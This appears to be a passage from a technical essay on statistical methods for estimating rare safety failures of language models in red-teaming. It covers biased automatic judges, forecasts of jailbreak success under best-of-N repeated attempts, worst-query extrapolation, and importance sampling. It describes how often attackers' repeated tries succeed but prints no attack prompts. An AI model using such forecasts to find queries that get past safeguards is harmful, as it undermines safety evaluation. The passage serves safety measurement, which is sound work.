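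Cancer researchers face the same problem in *basket trials*, which test one drug on several types of tumour. Daniells, Mozgunov and colleagues (2023) note in *A comparison of Bayesian information borrowing methods in basket trials* that borrowing information between groups can make estimates more precise when groups are small, but can also bias them. Full pooling is riskier. *Bayesian and frequentist approaches to sequential monitoring for futility* cites a trial with 4 to 26 patients per tumour type, where a pooled estimate would mostly reflect the types with the most patients. A pooled red-team rate has the same weakness if evaluators run more trials in some categories than in others.

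One solution is to use the data to judge whether a group belongs with the rest. *How to Add Baskets to an Ongoing Basket Trial with Information Borrowing* (2024) describes a model in which each group has a prior probability π of belonging to the common distribution and is otherwise analysed on its own. The final estimate averages the two results, weighted by how well each explains the data.

Suppose the example uses M = 500 for the common distribution and a flat prior for a category analysed alone. The common distribution gives a 2.3% probability of exactly two failures in 100 trials, and the flat prior gives 1.0%. If π is 0.5, the failing category has a 70% posterior probability of belonging with the others. Its estimate is a weighted average of 0.5% under the common distribution and 2.9% under the flat prior, 0.7 × 0.5% + 0.3 × 2.9%, or about 1.2%. The clean categories almost certainly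 belong together, and their estimates stay near 0.18%.

If π is 0.9 instead, the failing category's estimate falls to 0.6%. According to the paper on basket trials, researchers often have little or no information about π before a trial. The more flexible model therefore replaces one uncertain assumption with another, although it limits how much nine clean categories can lower the estimate for the tenth.

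If the evaluator knows that a category is different, it makes more sense to include this in the model. Several categories of hidden instructions could share one average rate, and several categories of direct requests another. If a category is the only one of its kind, there are no similar categories to inform its estimate, so the evaluator is back to an estimate of 2% and an upper bound of 6.2%.

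### Errors by the automatic judge

All these calculations assume that the judge labels every response correctly. An AI judge's *true-positive rate* (TPR) is the share of real failures that it flags, and its *false-positive rate* (FPR) is the share of safe responses that it flags. The expected share of flagged responses is

FPR + (TPR − FPR) × true failure rate

*Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses this formula to convert a limit on the true failure rate into a limit on the flagged rate. If the true rate is 0.1%, a judge that catches every failure but also flags 0.5% of safe responses would flag about 0.6% of all responses, or about one real failure and five false alarms per 1,000 trials.

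With this judge, the two failures in the ten-category example might be false alarms. Even a system that never failed would have three or more flagged responses in 1,000 trials about 88% of the time. Calculating every integral exactly would not correct the judge's errors.

Evaluators can correct for known error rates by rearranging the formula. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) does this and widens the confidence interval to account for uncertainty about the judge. In the example, the corrected failure rate would be (0.2% − 0.5%)/(100% − 0.5%), or about −0.3%, which in practice means zero.

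The judge's false-positive rate is difficult to measure precisely enough. If people label 200 safe responses and the true false-positive rate is 0.5%, the standard error of the measured rate is also about 0.5 percentage points, five times the failure rate being estimated. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 percentage points would take about 20,000 labelled safe responses.

Replacing the unknown false-positive rate with a cautious upper bound can also understate the probability that a positive result is correct. Winkler and colleagues became interested in the problem when a genetic screening test that had given about 13,000 correct negative results flagged the newborn daughter of one of them. The rule-of-three bound on the false-positive rate gave a 1.8% probability that she had the disorder, while a best estimate of that rate gave 5.3%.

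The same mistake is possible in red-teaming. If a judge raises no false alarms on 600 safe responses, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.5% on its false-alarm rate. If the evaluator treats that bound as the actual rate and expects a failure rate of 0.1%, each flagged response seems to have only a 17% chance of being a real failure. The evaluator might then dismiss real failures as false alarms.

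People can check every flagged response much more easily when there are few of them, and in the example there are only two. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) shows why checking matters for attacks that make many attempts and count as successful if the judge flags any one. With a false-positive rate of 0.5%, 100 attempts on a perfectly safe system would produce at least one false alarm 39% of the time. In one comparison in the paper, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest rate after correction for false positives.

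Checking flagged responses doesn't reveal the failures the judge missed. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) compared its automated judge with human labels on 400 responses and found that the judge missed 23.6% of successful jailbreaks overall and 33% in biology. If a judge catches 76.4% of failures, the upper bound for a category with no flagged responses in 100 trials rises from 2.95% to 3.9%. This change is larger than the drop from 1.4% to 1.3% in the earlier illustration of the INLA error.

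A judge's error rates measured on one set of responses may not apply to another. The judge in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* flagged 37.9% of safe responses in its validation test. If it did so everywhere, every hazard category would have a reported unsafe rate of about 38% or more, yet under jailbreak attacks all of the reported rates were below 23%. The validation responses were probably harder to judge than typical ones. The benchmark's documentation says not to treat its absolute rates as precise. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) finds that applying one set of judge error rates to several models can reverse which model appears better.

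Judge errors also distort σ. Suppose two categories have true failure rates of 0.01% and 1%, a gap of 4.6 in log-odds. If the judge flags 0.5% of safe responses in both, their flagged rates are about 0.5% and 1.5%, and the gap shrinks to 1.1. A hierarchical model would estimate σ too low and pull the two categories' estimates too close together. Differences in the judge's accuracy between categories can instead make σ too large. The judge in *AI Security Leaderboard* wrongly flagged 7.6% of safe responses about chemical threats but less than 3% in every other area, and a model fitted to its raw labels would count that gap as a real difference in risk.

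## Can a small sample predict failures at deployment scale?

A small sample can predict the total number of failures in deployment if it gives a good estimate of the average failure rate. It is much worse at predicting how many different queries will eventually produce a failure, or how often the worst query will fail. Both depend on how much failure rates vary between queries, and a sample with few failures contains little information about that variation.

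### When the average is enough

We can treat each query, meaning one request sent to the model, as a group with its own failure rate. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) estimates the number of failures in deployment by multiplying the number of queries by the average failure rate. At an average rate of 0.2%, a million queries would produce about 2,000 failures, whether all queries are equally risky or a few account for most of the failures.

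The average failure rate is also enough to calculate the chance of at least one failure, provided that each query is a new random draw and the model answers it once. For 1,000 such queries at an average rate of 0.2%, the chance is 1 − 0.998^1000, or 86%, however much the failure rate varies between queries.

These calculations don't cover an attacker who tries the same query again and again. Then the variation between queries matters a great deal.

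### How many queries will ever fail?

A query with failure rate p fails at least once in N independent attempts with probability 1 − (1−p)^N. Averaging over queries gives the share of them that fail at least once:

1 − E[(1−p)^N]

If every query has a failure rate of 0.2%, 86% of them fail at least once in 1,000 attempts. Now suppose the rates follow a Beta(0.1, 49.9) distribution, which has the same average. Half of the queries then have failure rates below about 0.001%, and a few have much higher ones. For a Beta(a, b) distribution, the expectation has an exact formula:

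E[(1−p)^N] = Γ(a+b)·Γ(b+N) / (Γ(b)·Γ(a+b+N))

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. Here it gives 0.74, so only 26% of the queries fail at least once. Both cases produce two failures per query on average, but in the second case all of them come from about a quarter of the queries.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured such shares directly by sending 313 harmful queries to five open-weight models. The most probable response from Llama-3.1-8B was harmful for 1.6% of the queries. When they drew 10,000 random responses to each query, 74% of the queries produced at least one harmful response. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 18%.

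In the hierarchical binomial model, an error in σ therefore carries over into the forecast. The table keeps the average failure rate at 0.2% and changes only σ:

| σ | Queries that fail at least once in 1,000 attempts | Failure rate exceeded by one query in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86% | none above 0.2% |
| 1 | 67% | 5% |
| 2 | 38% | 33% |

In the simulation with seven observations per group, INLA's estimate of σ² was a quarter lower than MCMC's. If the true σ is 2, underestimating σ² by that much raises the forecast in the middle column from 38% to 45% and lowers the one in the last column from 33% to 22%. It therefore makes failures look more widespread, and the worst queries look safer, than they really are.

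The lack of data matters more. In the earlier example of ten categories with two failures, 9% of such categories are forecast to fail at least once in 1,000 attempts if the pooling weight M is 10, compared with 86% if all categories are identical. The counts give little evidence about which case holds.

### Extrapolating from 100 attempts to 1,000

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) propose SABER, a method for such forecasts, in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*. SABER fits a Beta distribution to the counts from n attempts at each query. The likelihood has an exact formula, so the method needs no Laplace approximation.

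For a large number of attempts N, the share of queries that have never failed shrinks roughly in proportion to N^(−a), where a is the first parameter of the Beta distribution. SABER's main version starts from F_n, the share that failed at least once in the n attempts, and projects it forward:

F_N ≈ 1 − (1 − F_n)·(n/N)^a

Suppose 60% of queries fail within 100 attempts and a is 0.4. Ten times as many attempts would reduce the 40% that have not failed by a factor of 10^0.4, or about 2.5, leaving 16%. The forecast is therefore that 84% of queries fail within 1,000 attempts.

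Feng and colleagues tested SABER on 159 harmful queries with three automated attack methods, two models and two judges. Using 100 attempts per query, SABER predicted the share of queries that would fail within 1,000 attempts with a mean error of 1.66 percentage points. A simpler baseline, which put each query's observed failure rate p into 1 − (1−p)^N, had a mean error of 12.04 points. The baseline does badly because it treats a query with no failures in 100 attempts as one that can never fail. In one case where the true share was 92.6%, SABER predicted 89.4% and the baseline predicted 77.2%.

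In the same tests, one attack method had a lower success rate than another on single attempts but had overtaken it by 15 attempts. Ranking the two by average success rate would therefore give the wrong order for an attacker who keeps trying.

This is good evidence for a tenfold extrapolation when attacks often succeed. Between 72% and 100% of the queries had failed after 1,000 attempts, so the fit drew on many failures. If failures were rare, the estimate of a would depend on a handful of queries. SABER's confidence interval also comes from a normal curve around the best-fitting a, the same kind of approximation that breaks down for sparse counts in other settings.

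The formula needs care when failures are rare, because it assumes that N is much larger than b, the second parameter of the Beta distribution, and b can be large when failures are rare. Feng and colleagues report that b was usually below 2 in their data. For a Beta(1, 499) distribution, which has an average of 0.2%, the uncorrected formula gives 50% at 1,000 attempts, while the exact answer is 67%. Their correction replaces N with N + b + (a−1)/2 and recovers the exact answer in this example.

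### The shape of the distribution near zero

At large N, the queries that have not yet failed are those with extremely low failure rates, so the forecast depends on the shape of the failure-rate distribution near zero. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) proves that the curve follows a power law in N only if the density of failure rates near zero also follows a power law. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) derives the same kind of curve from the general formula. Schaeffer and colleagues use their result to explain an exception in published jailbreak data. Every prompt worked against Llama 3 8B within the number of attempts allowed, so no group of very resistant prompts slowed the curve.

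A Beta distribution follows such a power law near zero, but a normal distribution of log-odds does not. Choosing one over the other can greatly change long extrapolations. With an average rate of 0.2% and σ = 2.6, the normal model predicts that 25% of queries will fail within 1,000 attempts, close to the 26% from Beta(0.1, 49.9). At a million attempts, the normal model predicts 96% and the Beta model 63%.

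These models would be hard to distinguish with a small test. After 100 attempts per query, one predicts that 7.6% of queries will have failed and the other predicts 10.5%, a gap only slightly larger than the sampling error in a test with 159 queries.

In *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) explain why fitting a straight line to the logarithms of such a curve has the same problem. A mixture of two power laws can look like one of them at small N and follow the other at large N. Ordinary regression also assumes that the points on the curve are independent, but they aren't, because they come from the same attempts.

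Kazdan and colleagues instead fit a Beta distribution to the counts and make more of the attempts on queries that rarely cause a failure. For a related estimator, they derive the allocation of attempts that would be best if the true failure rates were known. It gives the most attempts to queries with a rate near 1/(2N), where N is the number of attempts being forecast. For 1,000 attempts, that rate is 0.05%. Queries that cause a failure half the time need few attempts, because they will almost certainly cause one within 1,000. The method assumes that each query's rate stays fixed, so it doesn't cover attackers who learn from earlier attempts.

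### Forecasting the worst query

An evaluator may care more about the most dangerous query in deployment than about the share of queries that ever produce a failure. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast that query's failure rate by extrapolating from the most dangerous queries in a test. In most of their experiments, they used the probability that the model assigns to a specific harmful response. They could calculate this without observing a failure, so they got useful information even about a query whose sampled responses were all harmless.

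They convert each query's failure rate to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), and find S(ψ), the share of test queries with a higher score. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies maxima, suggests that in many cases log S is close to a straight line at the top end:

log S(ψ) ≈ Aψ + B

Jones and colleagues fit A and B to the ten highest scores. One query in n should exceed the score at which S equals 1/n, so the forecast is

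ψ_n = −(log n + B)/A

They tested this with 100 to 1,000 test queries and simulated deployments of 10,000 to 90,000. The straight-line forecast of the worst query's failure rate was off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50). An alternative method, which fitted a normal distribution to all the scores, was off by 2.4 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 250). It also underestimated the rate 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the straight-line forecast.

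That comparison is a reason for caution about hierarchical models. A normal distribution is shaped mostly by typical queries, which may provide little information about the worst ones. The hierarchical binomial model applies its normal distribution to log-odds instead of these scores, but makes the same kind of assumption.

The straight-line method also has limits. It uses only ten scores, so its forecast varies with the particular queries in the test. Jones and colleagues extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude and assumed that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution.

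Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, analyse where this forecast goes wrong. Its error has three main parts:

- *Noise in the ranking.* The method assigns the highest test score a fixed rarity, but on average that score is rarer than the method assumes. This makes the forecast too high on average when the line uses ten scores.
- *Curvature.* If the true relationship bends instead of following a straight line, the forecast can be too high or too low.
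- *Missing kinds of query.* If deployment contains a rare, dangerous kind of query that the test lacks, the forecast is too low.

The queries missing from the test are the most worrying, because no reanalysis of the test can reveal them. In one of Schwarzer and Niekum's experiments, an especially effective kind of prompt made up 0.32% of all prompts. A test of 44 prompts would include none of this kind 87% of the time, but a deployment of 891 prompts would include at least one 94% of the time.

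Schwarzer and Niekum built that experiment to show the problem, but they also found it in real prompts. They took user prompts that had been marked as toxic and calculated the probability that a model's response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast for the worst prompt was too low for all eleven models. Jones and colleagues had found that the method's forecasts were more often too high, so the direction of the error seems to depend on the kinds of queries in the data.

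They propose changing the model instead of the forecast, by fine-tuning it so that its highest test scores predict its highest deployment scores. In two constructed settings, this cut the squared forecast error by factors of 14 and 60. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version cut the error by a factor of 3.2 and improved the forecast for 33 of 40 sets of prompts. The largest model they trained had 8 billion parameters. This approach requires a large set of training queries that already includes the dangerous kinds.

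### What clean tests can establish

When a test produces no failures, there is little to extrapolate from. Kaur asks how strongly such a result can favour one failure rate over another. Suppose the rate is either p or half of p. The probability of no failures in n independent trials under the higher rate, divided by its probability under the lower rate, is

Λ = [(1−p)/(1−p/2)]^n

A Λ of 0.5 means that a clean test halves the odds that the higher rate is correct. For small p, Λ is close to e^(−np/2), so reaching a given Λ takes about 2·ln(1/Λ)/p trials. Kaur calculates how many clean trials it takes to reduce the odds by different factors:

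| Higher failure rate | Odds halved | Odds cut tenfold | Odds cut a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 0.1% | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 0.001% | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

If a team can run at most 100,000 trials, a test without a failure cannot even halve the odds of the higher rate when that rate is below about 0.0014%, or one in 72,000. Kaur's bound varies with the number of trials the team can run and how much evidence it wants. Benchmarks are still useful, since 520 prompts without a failure are enough to cut the odds of a 1% failure rate more than tenfold.

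A failure rate below the upper bound estimated from testing can still cause many failures at deployment scale. After 100,000 trials with no failures, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.003%. At that rate, a billion queries would produce 30,000 failures.

The required number of trials is correct only if the trials are independent. Benchmark prompts often come in families of paraphrases, which produce similar outcomes. Kaur calculates that with ten prompts per family and a correlation of 0.1 between outcomes in the same family, 1,000 prompts provide about as much information as 526 independent ones.

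Benchmark prompts may also differ from the queries a model receives in deployment. Kaur compared two popular safety benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. This comparison covers ordinary use, and the benchmarks may resemble real attacks more closely. But without some assumption linking test queries to deployment queries, even a million trials without a failure put no upper limit on the failure rate in deployment.

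A test that better distinguishes unsafe models from acceptable ones can provide more evidence with far fewer trials. Suppose a red-team campaign would succeed against an unsafe model 90% of the time and against an acceptable one 10% of the time. One unsuccessful campaign then provides as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean prompts would at a failure rate of 0.1%. However, the evaluator has to know both success rates, and Kaur notes that almost no laboratory reports even the rate against unsafe models.

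### Making failures less rare

Ordinary sampling requires many trials because most contain no failure. Kim, Gu and colleagues calculate in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* that estimating a failure rate of 0.001% with a standard error one-tenth of that rate takes about 10 million trials. They found that a few inputs caused most of the failures on mathematics problems. Sampling those inputs more often reduced the number of model runs needed by a factor of up to 156.

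This is a form of importance sampling, the reweighting technique that analysts can also use to check a Laplace approximation. It makes failures more common than they would naturally be, then gives each one a smaller weight to compensate. Angell and colleagues apply it to a model's responses to a single query. They draw k responses from an altered version of the model that fails more often, and estimate the original model's failure rate as

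p̂ = (1/k)·Σ w_i·h_i, with w_i = P_original(x_i) / P_altered(x_i)

Here x_i is a response, and h_i is 1 if the judge labels it a failure and 0 otherwise. The weight w_i is the probability of that response under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. The estimate is unbiased if the altered model can produce every failure that the original can.

As an idealised example, suppose the original model fails once in 10,000 responses and the altered one makes every failing response exactly 2,000 times as likely, so it fails 20% of the time. In 500 responses, the altered model would produce about 100 failures, each with a weight of 1/2,000. The estimated failure rate would be (100 × 1/2,000)/500, or 0.01%, with a relative standard error of about 9%. Ordinary sampling would need 1.25 million responses to be as precise.

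Real gains are smaller because no altered model raises the probability of every failing response by the same factor. Angell and colleagues report that they needed 10 to 20 times fewer responses to match the estimates from ordinary sampling. They could estimate rates of around 0.01% from 500 responses. They compared their estimates with figures from 10,000 ordinary responses per query. At a rate of 0.01%, a sample of that size would contain about one failure, so the comparison is rough for the rarest failures.

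A precise estimate for one query may not apply to a slightly different one. Angell and colleagues rewrote each query 25 times without trying to make it more effective, and some rewrites changed the failure rate by several orders of magnitude. They also used estimates from 30% of the rewritten queries to forecast the highest failure rate among the other 70%, with good results. But the split was random, so almost every original query had rewrites in both parts, and a forecast for a new kind of query would be harder.

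A related method blends the tested model with a less safety-trained version, measures the failure rates of several blends that fail often, and extrapolates to the tested model without using weights. In an experiment with Qwen 3 4B, this needed up to 30 times fewer responses than ordinary sampling. The experiment measured how well each method separated prompts that failed at least once in 100,000 responses from prompts that never did, so it is better evidence that the method can find risky prompts than that it can estimate their exact failure rates. The extrapolation could also be wrong if the tested model fails in different ways from the less safety-trained version.

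### When a few weights dominate

A model writes a response one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the weight for the whole response is the product of the weights for its tokens, so small differences compound. If the original model gives each token 1.05 times the probability that the altered model does, the weight for a 200-token response is 1.05^200, or about 17,000.

Very unequal weights make an estimate unstable. Suppose 500 responses contain ten failures, nine with a weight of 0.0001 and one with a weight of 0.01. The estimated failure rate is 0.0022%, and over 90% of it comes from a single response. The effective sample size of these ten failures is 1.2, so they provide about as much information as one failure in an ordinary sample.

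Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, track the effective sample size while they train the altered model, and keep that model closer to the original if the effective sample size falls. They tested the method on more than 300 rare events whose true probabilities they could establish independently, some as low as one in a billion. For one type of event with probabilities between one in 10 million and one in a billion, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, with training included. For events rarer than one in 10 million, estimates from 128 GPT-2 responses were still rough, with the error staying within a factor of about 16 in 95% of runs, on average. The models were small, with at most 2.6 billion parameters.

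A high effective sample size can be falsely reassuring. Suppose a model fails in one way with probability 0.0001% and in another with probability 0.001%. Suppose also that the altered model makes only the first kind of failure more common. A few hundred responses would probably contain no failures of the second kind. The weights would look stable, but the estimate would be about eleven times too low.

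In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) calculate only a lower bound on the failure rate, because their search for harmful responses may miss some. They add up the probabilities that the original model assigns to the harmful responses they find. If a search finds three different harmful responses with probabilities of 2, 3 and 5 in 10 million, the failure rate for that query must be at least one in a million. This bound has no sampling error, although it relies on the judge being right about each response. A random sample with no failures cannot give a lower bound above zero using the usual confidence interval. The method can show that a model is unsafe, but it cannot show that a model is safe because it gives no upper bound.

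### Why weighted failures are not binomial counts

A binomial count weights every failure equally, so the numbers of failures and trials contain all the information about the failure rate. With importance sampling, the weights also matter. Ten equally weighted failures are much stronger evidence than the ten unequally weighted ones above, and an analyst who entered either set as "10 failures in 500" would estimate the altered model's failure rate instead of the original's.

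Multiplying the estimated rate by the number of responses doesn't solve this. In the idealised example, it would give 0.05 failures in 500 trials, which would provide almost no information under a binomial model, even though the estimate had a relative error of only 9%.

An analyst can still use weighted estimates in a hierarchical model by taking the logarithm of each query's estimated failure rate, along with its standard error. If the error in the logarithm is roughly normal, the group's likelihood can be treated as a normal curve in log p, which nearly equals the log-odds when failures are rare. The distribution of log-odds across groups is also normal, and the product of two normal curves is another normal curve, so the Laplace approximation to each group's integral is exact.

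Importance sampling could therefore remove the Laplace error by replacing sparse counts with reasonably precise estimates. But the standard errors of these estimates are unreliable when a few weights dominate. If a query produces no failures even under the altered model, its estimated rate is zero and the logarithm is undefined.

### Splitting a rare failure into steps

*Multilevel splitting* breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. It requires a score that measures how close a trial came to failure, and a series of thresholds L_1, L_2 and so on up to the score that counts as failure:

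P(failure) = P(score ≥ L_1) · P(score ≥ L_2 | score ≥ L_1) · …

If each of six steps has a probability of 10%, the failure rate is their product, one in a million. At each step, the algorithm discards the cases below the threshold, copies the others and makes small random changes to the copies to find more cases above the threshold. With 1,000 independent cases at every step, the relative standard error of the estimated failure rate would be about 23%. Ordinary sampling would need over 18 million trials for the same precision. In practice, the copies resemble each other, which makes the error larger.

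*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) applied multilevel splitting to the internal activations of small language models with one to four layers. It estimated how often a random input would make a particular token the model's top choice, with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Earlier importance-sampling methods often found no such input for the rarest tokens and returned an estimate of zero. Multilevel splitting reduced this problem, but it explored a simplified distribution fitted to the activations, and any mismatch with the real distribution biases the estimate.

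The best method depended on how heavily Parulekar and Liu penalised underestimates relative to overestimates. When they penalised both about equally, multilevel splitting beat the best competing method in the one- and four-layer models and almost tied with it in the two-layer model. The competing method tended to overestimate, so it could do better when they penalised underestimates much more heavily.

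For red-teaming, the main obstacle is finding a suitable score. A judge that labels each response only as a failure or not gives the algorithm no intermediate steps to work with. Yang and colleagues point out that the ideal score would be the probability that an unfinished response will end in failure. Before the model has written anything, that probability is the failure rate the evaluator is trying to estimate.
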